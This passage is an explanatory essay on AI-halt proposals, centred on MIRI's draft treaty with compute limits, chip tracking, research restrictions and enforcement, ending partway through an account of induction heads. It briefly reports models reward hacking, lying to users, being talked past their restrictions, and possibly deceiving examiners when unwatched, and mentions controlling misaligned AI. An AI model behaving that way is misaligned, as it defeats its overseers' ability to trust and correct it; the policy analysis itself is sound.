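# Plans that depend on halting AI development, and what happens to them if the halt is not total

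## What it means for a plan to depend on a halt

A halt-dependent plan is one that loses most of its value unless governments halt the development of artificial intelligence (AI) and the halt lasts. Here, a halt means an enforced stop to the advance of general AI capabilities, worldwide unless stated otherwise. It allows people to keep using existing models. Those who propose such plans expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to be catastrophic, and some expect it to kill everyone. Many people share much of that fear but reject the plans because they doubt that a halt will happen or that it would last.

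Disagreement about whether to expect a halt matters well before anyone signs a treaty, because people who expect one may want to restrict research that people who don't would gladly fund.

### Chips, data and algorithms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. To make one, a company collects an enormous amount of data (text, computer code, images, and more recently the output of other models) and feeds it to a network of adjustable numbers. Chips change those numbers a little at a time until the network predicts the data well. Further training then rewards the network for useful answers. The algorithms are the layout of the network and the procedure for adjusting its numbers.

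Chips are the easiest of these ingredients to police. Data is easy to copy and people can carry algorithms in their heads, but somebody has to manufacture, house and power a chip. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, give the details in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. Only a few firms can fabricate AI chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that high-end chips require. One Nvidia H100, among the most common AI chips in mid-2025, cost about $30,000. Training a leading model took more than 100,000 chips running for months, each drawing about as much power as an American home. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think that satellites and power lines would reveal large datacentres.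 They describe their proposal as a first draft and say they are not experts in international law.

Training compute, the usual measure of the scale of training, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It equals the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100 in a training run, then 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days. A bill in the US House of Representatives would treat a system as "advanced" above that total, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An inspector can compare such a figure with a company's chip count and electricity use. Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, though most researchers in 2023 considered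 it a good one, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks.

Training compute becomes a less accurate proxy for a model's capability over time, because algorithmic progress lets developers get more capability from the same compute. Mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word, is one such improvement. A fixed ceiling on compute therefore permits stronger models as the years pass. Under the House bill, a cabinet secretary would adjust the threshold annually. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky called for a ceiling that moves steadily downward.

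A halt is meant to provide time, mainly for alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. Alignment is difficult because a model can behave well in every test and still have goals that would show only once it was powerful, or once nobody was watching. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained model, beyond its inputs and outputs. A researcher might use it to find out whether a model that gives a reassuring answer has internally worked out a different one.

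Nobody knows how much time alignment needs, but Yudkowsky has offered a rough estimate. AI took more than 60 years to get from its first proposals to the systems of 2023, and he thinks making superhuman systems safe could take at least half as long. He also thinks researchers would have to succeed on the first attempt, since a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, notes that alignment researchers work better when they have advanced models to experiment on. A halt would therefore give them more years but withhold the newer models they would most like to study.

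### Four kinds of stop

People have used the word "pause" for very different proposals. After taking part in the 2023 debate, David Manheim concluded that many opponents had been arguing against something other than what supporters meant.

A single company can pause on its own. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that in November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that small, a company has little room to pause. Once it has waited longer than its lead, a rival is at the frontier and further waiting no longer delays progress there.

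In a conditional pause, developers or governments choose a danger sign in advance, perhaps a model's ability to break into computers or spread copies of itself, and stop development if tests detect it. Astral Codex Ten sets out the reasoning under the name "surgical pause". The best time to stop is just before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers then have the most informative models to work with. The best length is slightly less than the lead over less careful rivals. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West should stop for just under two years. But nobody may know how close the danger is or how long the lead is, and proponents can only advise caution about both. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) wants a prohibition now, "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

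In an internationally managed slowdown, governments jointly set the pace of development. *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes one. The plan requires verification, meaning methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping to an agreement. It also requires somebody to decide repeatedly whether the next model is safe enough to build, and much of the disagreement with advocates of a full halt is about that decision. Supervised progress brings benefits at a tolerable risk if examiners can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. But if a model can deceive its examiners, or do damage from inside the test environment, supervised progress still ends in an unsafe model and a total stop is the better policy.

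A worldwide halt removes the decision for as long as it lasts. Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite moratorium on large training runs in every country, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted states to shut down the large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre with an airstrike. MIRI has since drafted an international agreement for a halt.

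These categories can overlap. Governments could, for instance, sign a treaty today for a worldwide halt that begins only when a danger sign appears.

### Where the value of a plan lies

A plan depends on a halt if a partial halt would achieve little beyond delay. An island that closes its ports to keep out a disease to which its people have no immunity has a plan of this kind. If one infected sailor is enough to start an epidemic, turning away ninety-nine ships and admitting the hundredth leaves the islanders about as badly off as admitting them all, apart from the delay. Spending the same money on hospital beds gains something from each partial step, because each bed saves somebody however many ships land.

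Let *p* be the probability that governments achieve a halt and it holds, *H* the value of a plan in that case, and *F* its value otherwise. The plan's expected value is *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*, and the plan is halt-dependent when *F* is small compared with *H*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt-dependent plan is worth 100 if the halt holds and 5 if it does not, while a plan of partial steps is worth 40 and 25. If *p* is 10%, the halt-dependent plan has an expected value of 14.5 and the plan of partial steps 26.5. If *p* is 50%, the expected values are 52.5 and 32.5. The two plans are equal at 25%. So two people can agree about what each plan would achieve in each case and still choose differently because one of them thinks a halt is more likely. An advocate of a halt can fairly add that *p* is not fixed, and that working for a halt raises it.

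The claim that *F* is small for AI rests on the premise that any single developer who builds superintelligence with present methods brings catastrophe on everyone, just as one sailor brings the disease. Someone who rejects that premise, and expects harm to grow gradually with the number and power of systems, will find value in a halt that covers most but not all of the world.

Even people who accept the premise see some value in partial measures. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* that a research ban would slow algorithmic progress even if some people violated it, and that tracking chips now would make it possible to intervene later. But these measures are worth little unless somebody uses the extra time or the option to intervene. Given how Yudkowsky and Soares see the danger, most of the measures' value still depends on a later halt.

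*F* can also be negative. Chips keep improving during a pause that restricts only training, and when the pause ends, companies may use the accumulated hardware to make one large jump instead of several small ones. People call a stock of unused chips, data or ideas an overhang. If careful developers obey the pause and careless ones ignore it, the careful ones also fall behind. Astral Codex Ten gave both effects as reasons against a simple six-month pause.

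A halt must also last at least until people have solved the problem it was meant to give them time to solve. Yudkowsky's rough estimate for that was 30 years or more. Astral Codex Ten tried drastic limits on computing resources in a forecasting tool that predicted a singularity, roughly the point at which AI transforms everything, in 2040. The limits moved that date to 2070 at the latest, a delay of 30 years. On these numbers, a successful halt would last about as long as the shortest time Yudkowsky considered reasonable. Both figures are loose guesses from 2023.

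### Calls for a halt since 2023

The first call to reach a wide public was fairly modest. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed, but the companies carried on. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop them, because executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". Hardly anyone seems to have wanted exactly what the letter requested. The organisers of the 2023 debate could not find a participant to defend a six-month pause, though many had signed. Yudkowsky replied to the letter in TIME the same month, arguing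 that six months would not come close to closing the gap between capabilities and safety, so the large training runs had to end everywhere.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument to general readers in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the New York Times profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), the reporter recalled that Yudkowsky, at their first meeting, put the reporter's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5 percent. On 22 October, the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories ranged from Steve Bannon to Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public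 support. The statement later passed 134,000 signatures.

Signatories disagree about what they signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, contrasted the statement with the temporary pause of 2023 and called it a demand for a global ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who described the statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The wording supports either reading, because the prohibition has no end date but can be lifted if certain conditions are met. As written, it is also narrower than Yudkowsky's moratorium, because it does not cover weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, and that preventing superintelligence therefore means stopping AI research and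 development entirely.

In 2026 the idea reached legislatures, with bills in the United States and the United Kingdom (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American proposal in September. It combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause on training advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set safety rules. The Standard describes both versions as still in committee. On 30 November, Amodei published an essay asking Congress for laws to slow AI down, but he called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Two days later Sanders asked the Senate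 for both the pause and the ban (Mint, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor*, 2026).

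## The case that only a full halt is safe, and the agreement proposed to achieve it

MIRI's technical governance team wants every country to halt AI development and thinks the halt may have to last for decades, so a national pause like the one Sanders proposed would not satisfy it. In November 2025 the team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which gives its reasons and includes a draft agreement that governments could sign. The case rests on three claims: that developers will not have solved alignment by the time they can build superintelligence, that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model, and that one project anywhere endangers everyone.

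### Why every country would have to stop

A model's behaviour emerges from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than from rules that developers write line by line. A large model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. Researchers can sometimes identify features inside a model that correspond to particular inputs, but nobody can edit the weights to give a model a chosen goal, or predict with confidence how it will act in situations unlike its training.

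Scher and colleagues take the failures of 2025's models as a sign of how far developers have to go. People could still word requests so that frontier models produced what their developers had tried to prevent. Models also "reward hacked", meaning that they found unintended ways to score well on a task, and they lied to users, although developers worked to stop both. Developers can observe such failures and try again, but with superintelligence they might get no second attempt, because the hardest problems are likely to appear only in a model powerful enough to make a failure permanent. The failures so far show that present methods are unreliable, but not that developers will fail to improve them in time. Scher and colleagues admit that they offer intuitions on this point and no full defence.

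Scher and colleagues also expect AI to advance quickly once it can do AI research. Each generation of systems could then help build the next, and the step to substantially superhuman AI might take months or a few years. In the independent forecasts they cite, the median dates for the start of this process fall between 2028 and 2033.

The claim about training runs is that no developer can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before training it, or promise to stop one run short of the dangerous one. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk he gave that August, compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows that the edge is getting closer but not where it is, and so should brake now. For this reason the draft agreement covers much more than superintelligence itself. It defines superintelligence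 as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which a regulator could not safely test for. Signatories would therefore treat any unauthorised training above the agreed limits as an attempt to build it.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not restrict anyone else, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching the present frontier, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to reach superintelligence.

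The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. The world has lived with those four failures, but Scher and colleagues think it could not live with one superintelligence, whose creation they rank with a mass thermonuclear exchange. More hopefully, a government that understood the danger would have nothing to gain by cheating, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders along with everybody else, whereas a bomb gives its owner an advantage over rivals. MIRI does not think every country has to sign, as long as the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access to them.

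The case for a halt does not require certainty that AI will cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues repeatedly cite a 10% chance of human extinction and call it unacceptable. They point out that nuclear regulators impose strict safeguards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% also gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25%.

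A 10% risk would justify drastic precautions, but it does not determine which ones. Someone who believes that supervised development would cut the risk from 10% to 1% could accept that figure and conclude that governments should supervise development rather than halt it. To justify a halt, MIRI also has to show that less drastic plans would fail.

### MIRI's answers to cheaper plans

A less drastic plan is to continue development for now and pause later, as in the "surgical pause" described earlier. MIRI objects that nobody would know when to pause, and that pausing too late would change what governments have to control. As long as no dangerous model exists, inspectors need only prevent large training runs, and people can go on using the models they have. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, running it (inference) could do harm, so inspectors would have to find out what people were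 running on every large collection of chips. A model that can do AI research is a particular problem, because it could find training methods efficient enough to make up for a shortage of chips.

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that simply running existing models could obviously bring superintelligence much closer. Much of their plan depends on that judgement, which is probably the part of the paper that will become outdated fastest.

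Waiting also gives people time to hide AI hardware, and chips spread to more owners each year. The authors doubted in 2025 that any government had a large secret AI facility, but they expected that to change as governments grasped what was at stake. Scher pointed out in his talk that a government expecting inspectors in a year could use that time to build a secret datacentre.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that a five-year pause starting now might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race. They want a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and because leaders can end a long halt early if the work goes well. They also think that governments would need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power even if researchers solved alignment quickly. These are reasons to prefer a halt without a fixed end date. They don't settle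 whether a five-year pause would be worth having if nothing longer were possible, though the concession suggests that it would.

Some developers hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team for this purpose in 2023 and later disbanded it, and automating this research is a main focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Scher and colleagues say that such a plan might work if a company had a detailed one and was far more cautious than the field is today. But the first human-level systems may not be capable enough to solve the alignment of superintelligence quickly, and the more capable systems that could solve it are also more dangerous to build. The researchers would also have to trust the system's work, so it must either be aligned already or be controlled so tightly that it produces honest results even if it is misaligned. Scher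 and colleagues think both are unlikely, and doubt that anyone could be confident of having achieved either.

Societies manage most dangerous technologies by building better defences. MIRI replies that attack will sometimes be much cheaper than defence, as may be true of biological weapons. Defences may also come too late. AI might eventually help engineers secure every power grid and hospital against AI-assisted hacking, but AI systems able to attack them would probably arrive before that work was finished. Superintelligence might also produce kinds of weapon that nobody has prepared for, and the strategy would fail if even one of them could not be defended against. This is a good argument against relying on defence alone, but not against building defences, which Scher and colleagues call noble work.

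### How much rests on alignment

Most of the case for preferring decades of prohibition to ordinary regulation depends on the claim about alignment. If developers could reliably make a superintelligence do what they intended, it would matter much less that nobody can say which training run will produce one. A project abroad would still threaten its rivals' power, and perhaps their freedom, but no longer every human life. Scher and colleagues also list misuse, war and tyranny among the reasons for a halt, but they think humanity would probably survive those.

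The most conspicuous people who reject the claim are building the models. OpenAI's former team and Anthropic's current one both bet that alignment can keep up, with AI doing much of the work. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He seems to agree with MIRI about what would follow from the claim, but to think the claim is false or at least unproven. Most researchers in the survey also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, though the results don't show whether they think alignment is easy or are optimistic for some other reason.

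Both companies have a commercial interest in being right about this. But MIRI's paper does not show that they are wrong, since it only outlines a couple of objections to automated alignment research and refers readers to longer debates elsewhere. Readers who are still unsure whether alignment can keep pace have some reason to support a halt, because a mistake would be irreversible. The strength of that reason depends on how unsure they are and on the downsides of a halt.

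### Limits on training

The draft agreement has fifteen articles, each with notes on the reasoning behind it and on precedents in earlier treaties. The draft presents its numbers as best guesses that governments would need to revise.

A coalition led by the United States and China would run the halt. The two countries would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would carry out inspections and keep the technical rules current. The earlier *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives the Council fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries, and lets a majority settle most questions. The November version gives up much of this broad representation to gain speed and the support of the two governments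 whose participation is indispensable.

Article IV bans training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must hand over the training code, provide access to the data and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. Either inspector can refuse. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the Technical Body can pause the run if it sees something alarming. Below 10²², anyone may train freely. The website's draft was more lenient about approval, since a developer who heard nothing for 30 days could go ahead.

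A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Developers have released the weights of many of these models, and governments can't recall every copy, but they can still stop people from using large amounts of computing to improve them. The Technical Body could make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology.

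These limits are well below the computing that companies were already using to train models in 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3 and about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for its freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B. All three would have been illegal under the agreement because they exceed its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by a factor of three to five. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above that limit as of mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the agreement for general readers, puts about 30 of them above 10²⁵, beginning with GPT-4 in 2023. The ban would therefore start at less than a tenth of the computing used to train GPT-4, and at a tenth of the House bill's threshold for an "advanced" system.

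The limit is this low, even though none of those models has destroyed anything, partly because the authors want a margin for error and partly because algorithmic progress will make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produce a stronger model by the time governments sign than it did in 2025. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can measure that before training, so the agreement limits computing instead. States have accepted limits below what they already possessed before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

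### Finding the chips

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they can tell who is training AI models. Article V therefore requires governments to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site that inspectors can visit. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work on the same task.

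The number 16 comes from arithmetic. At its peak, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on numbers stored in 16 bits, and twice as many on numbers stored in 8 bits, a format called FP8. A training run never keeps a chip busy all the time. If 16 chips work in FP8 and achieve half their peak speed, together they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Dividing 10²² by that rate gives roughly 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Dividing 10²⁴ by it gives 63 million seconds, which is two years. (This works out at about 10¹⁵ a second for each chip, more than double the rate assumed earlier for a training run in 2025. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic.)

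So the owner of the largest cluster that can legally stay out of sight could do a monitored run in about a week without telling anyone, but would need two years to reach the ban. Scher and colleagues worked out the times for other sizes as well, and drew up a schedule for registering each of them:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
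| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

For most cluster sizes, the last column roughly matches the one before it, so inspectors should know about a cluster by about the time it could finish a forbidden run. Article V is stricter and allows only 120 days for every cluster above 16 chips. That looks hard to achieve, because the paper describes detection as easy for clusters of 100,000 chips, probably easy for 10,000, uncertain for 1,000, and likely to be quite difficult below 100. At $30,000 a chip, a hidden cluster of 100 would cost about $3 million and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in four months.

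Training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP is a long way from building superintelligence, since dozens of models have passed that mark without incident. A few undetected clusters would matter most if algorithms improved, which is why the proposed agreement combines the compute limit with a ban on research.

To find the datacentres that satellites would miss, governments would require owners to report them, and would check the reports against sales records, interviews with technicians and tips from whistleblowers. Smuggling complicates the task, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now, but those with small clusters might have to move them into somebody else's building.

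New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. In his talk, Scher guessed that about three factories produce all the main processors for AI chips, and proposed tracking everything that leaves them. Under Article VI, a plant that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Signatories could buy chips from one another fairly freely, but selling chipmaking machines would require the consent of the whole Executive Council, since a country might join, build up an industry and then leave. Countries outside the agreement would ordinarily get neither chips nor machines. The Council could also cap the number of chips made each year.

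Inspectors must then check what operators do with the chips at the declared sites. Operators may use them to answer users' questions with an existing model, but not to train a large new one. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer questions can work in small separate groups. If the cables between the groups are slow, the operator can run existing models but can hardly train a new one. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the operator's work to check that it matches what the operator declared. Scher admits that this research is at an early stage, and that better methods could make it possible to train models over slow cables. Where inspectors can't tell what chips are doing, Article VII requires the operator to switch them off.

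### Restricting research

If the agreement capped only computing power, algorithmic progress would undo the cap. Under Article VIII, governments would therefore also restrict research that would "materially advance toward ASI [artificial superintelligence] or undermine verification of compliance with this Agreement."

The article lists four kinds of research. The broadest is better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or sharply cut the computing developers need. Another is methods of training across scattered sites that would let someone build superintelligence out of inspectors' sight, or that are designed to get around the training limits. The other two are advances in manufacturing AI chips and designs for faster or more efficient chips. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same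 work, which makes a secret datacentre harder to spot.

A division of the Technical Body would sort restricted research into "controlled" and "banned". Governments must monitor controlled research and make it available for review. They must prevent banned research, and may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The list is broad so that no one can evade the ban by splitting the work across countries. If a company in one country hires someone in a second to do banned research on chips in a third, all three governments have broken the agreement.

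The agreement allows and encourages research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks. The article doesn't mention interpretability, so whether it covers any of that work depends on how officials read the clause about training methods, and they would have wide discretion. The division can change its own categories unless the United States or China vetoes the change. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body can change their boundaries immediately for 30 days.

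Scher and colleagues are reluctant to restrict research, which they call "normally a bad idea." As a precedent, they cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it. It remains unclear whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before a higher court could rule. A ban on AI research would face the same uncertainty and affect many more people. The 1946 law covered a field that the government had largely created, while AI research developed in universities and companies that publish much of it openly.

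### Enforcement

A government that suspected another of cheating would first ask it about the suspected violation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

The Council acts by consensus and initially has two members, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory, a weakness the paper does not discuss. Under the website's draft, a majority of the fifteen members could have approved an inspection. The November draft relies instead on the two powers spying on each other. Both would run their own verification programmes and receive everything that the Technical Body learns.

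Besides inspections, the agreement provides for escalating penalties. Signatories would first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, or if there is no time for them, Article XII permits "Protective Actions": sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities. The draft thus allows what Yudkowsky proposed, bombing a rogue datacentre, but under conditions. An attacking state would need credible evidence and would have to limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what would make it stop, and not use the attack to take territory or change a regime. It would not need the Security Council's permission, but the Council would review the action afterwards.

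Treaties usually leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it because they think it is central to making the agreement work, and because a written rule may restrain a state that wants a pretext to use force. Most of their precedents come from Iran, where the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many uranium centrifuges in 2010, and where Israel and the United States carried out airstrikes in June 2025. Abecassis, one of the paper's authors, likens the arrangement to a defensive military coalition among former rivals.

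Signatories would promise not to retaliate against a measured strike, but Article XII also applies to countries that never signed and so never made that promise. The danger would depend mainly on which countries stay out, since a strike on a nuclear power would be far more dangerous than a strike on Iran.

A country would gain little freedom by leaving the agreement. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would still be subject to Article XII afterwards. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. The proposal mentions more drastic safeguards that governments could add, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

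### When the halt would end

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, though they leave the details open to debate. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems in their field over several years, and there would have to be an established consensus that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models. Development would then resume in a single project under worldwide monitoring. Leaders might also wait until they had dealt with unemployment and the concentration of power.

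These conditions appear in the commentary, and none of the agreement's fifteen articles contains a test for ending the halt. Governments would end it by amending the agreement, which requires consensus in the Executive Council. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the halt in place indefinitely, for any reason. It is also hard to see how researchers could show that a method works on superintelligence before anyone has built one. They might prove it mathematically, or test the method on weaker systems and argue that the result carries over, but the people who must agree to end the halt would probably still disagree about whether it does. MIRI would consider ending the halt too late a much smaller mistake than ending it too early.

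### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues are fairly open about the drawbacks. The world would go without the benefits of more capable AI for as long as the halt lasted, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might expose military and commercial secrets, and AI companies and financial markets would lose money. In his talk, Scher illustrated the scale by comparing the market for ozone-damaging chemicals, worth around $10 billion when governments agreed to phase them out, with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion in 2025. Market size and stock-market value are different measures, but the gap is large enough to support his point.

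The most serious objection may be that the agreement would help authoritarian governments. It concentrates computing in a few places and has states track where researchers work and question them about what they do. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from keeping that control permanently. They add that governments already run extensive surveillance, control exports and inspect nuclear plants. They also argue that narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control would limit abuse.

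The reply is most persuasive to people who do not share MIRI's main premise. A superintelligence could make its owner a dictator only if it were aligned with that owner, and MIRI expects that one built with present methods would not be. Someone who thinks alignment is achievable should worry about those ten people, but could try to avoid a private tyranny in other ways, such as joint development under public control, and so may see no need to accept decades of monitoring. People who already agree with MIRI about alignment hardly need the reply, because almost any government is better than extinction. The paper runs to more than fifty pages but covers the safeguards in one short passage.

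The agreement also risks being too lenient because it lets people keep their chips. A government that expelled the inspectors could start a forbidden training run immediately. If signatories destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a government a decade or more. This delay, called the breakout time, would give others far more time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and are optimistic that close monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules will be enough.

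The paper's largest concession is that the political will to adopt such an agreement does not exist. It states that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. It takes the view that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and it includes a staged route that starts with much smaller steps. MIRI adds that political will often appears suddenly, for instance after a crisis or a near miss.

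The plan proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) gets weaker the longer it goes unadopted. They claimed in November 2025 that it would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", and warned that advances in AI could reduce its effectiveness. When the paper came out in a conference's proceedings in July 2026, they repeated the claim and the warning, and still reported no political will. In those eight months, companies could make more chips and improve algorithms, and any government that wanted a secret datacentre could have been building one.

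## Why someone seeking a halt might restrict interpretability research

Officials enforcing Article VIII would soon have to decide whether to restrict the work of interpretability laboratories. Researchers usually count interpretability as safety work because it could let developers read a model's goals instead of guessing them, but people who want a halt have several reasons to be wary of it. Developers can use what they learn about one model to improve the next. A partial success may persuade leaders that AI is safe enough to continue. Inspectors may also be unable to tell a legal interpretability project from an illegal attempt to build stronger models.

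These worries call for different remedies. Someone who fears that the research will improve models may ask researchers to keep some results secret, while someone who fears false reassurance may prefer that researchers work on something else. Only the problem of inspection is a reason for a legal restriction, and the people who developed these arguments have mostly not asked for one.

### When understanding a model helps improve it

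Capability spillover is the unintended help that safety research gives to people building more powerful models. Developers have found many of their improvements by trial and error. Someone who understood why a design worked might be able to skip many of the trials. Trials also become more expensive as models grow, which gives companies more reason to seek that understanding.

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supports interpretability research and thinks it is some of the best work that large numbers of people can do in small steps. But he does not think researchers should do all of it in the open indefinitely. When they learn something that could significantly advance the frontier, he wants them to share it only within a network of people from several organisations who have promised not to use it that way.

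Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights, and he accepted that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that if researchers ever understood models well enough to make a real difference to humanity's chances, they would stumble on serious capability improvements first, so they would have to stop publishing before then. He also thought that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with the people who openly publish capabilities research, long before turning to interpretability. He left the decision to the researchers and did not propose a ban.

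An architecture from December 2022 called Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3, made some people take spillover more seriously. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each word with earlier ones and draw information from those that seem relevant. Researchers at Anthropic had looked inside transformers to learn how they pick up patterns from the text they are given, and found that a pair of attention units working together was part of the explanation.

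Suppose a text contains the name "Mrs Dalloway" and, some pages later, the word "Mrs" again. A unit in an early layer attaches to each word a record of the word before it, so "Dalloway" carries the information that it followed "Mrs". When the model reaches the second "Mrs", a unit in a later layer, called an induction head, picks out "Dalloway" by that record and predicts that it will come next. The model has learned something from the page without any change to its weights.

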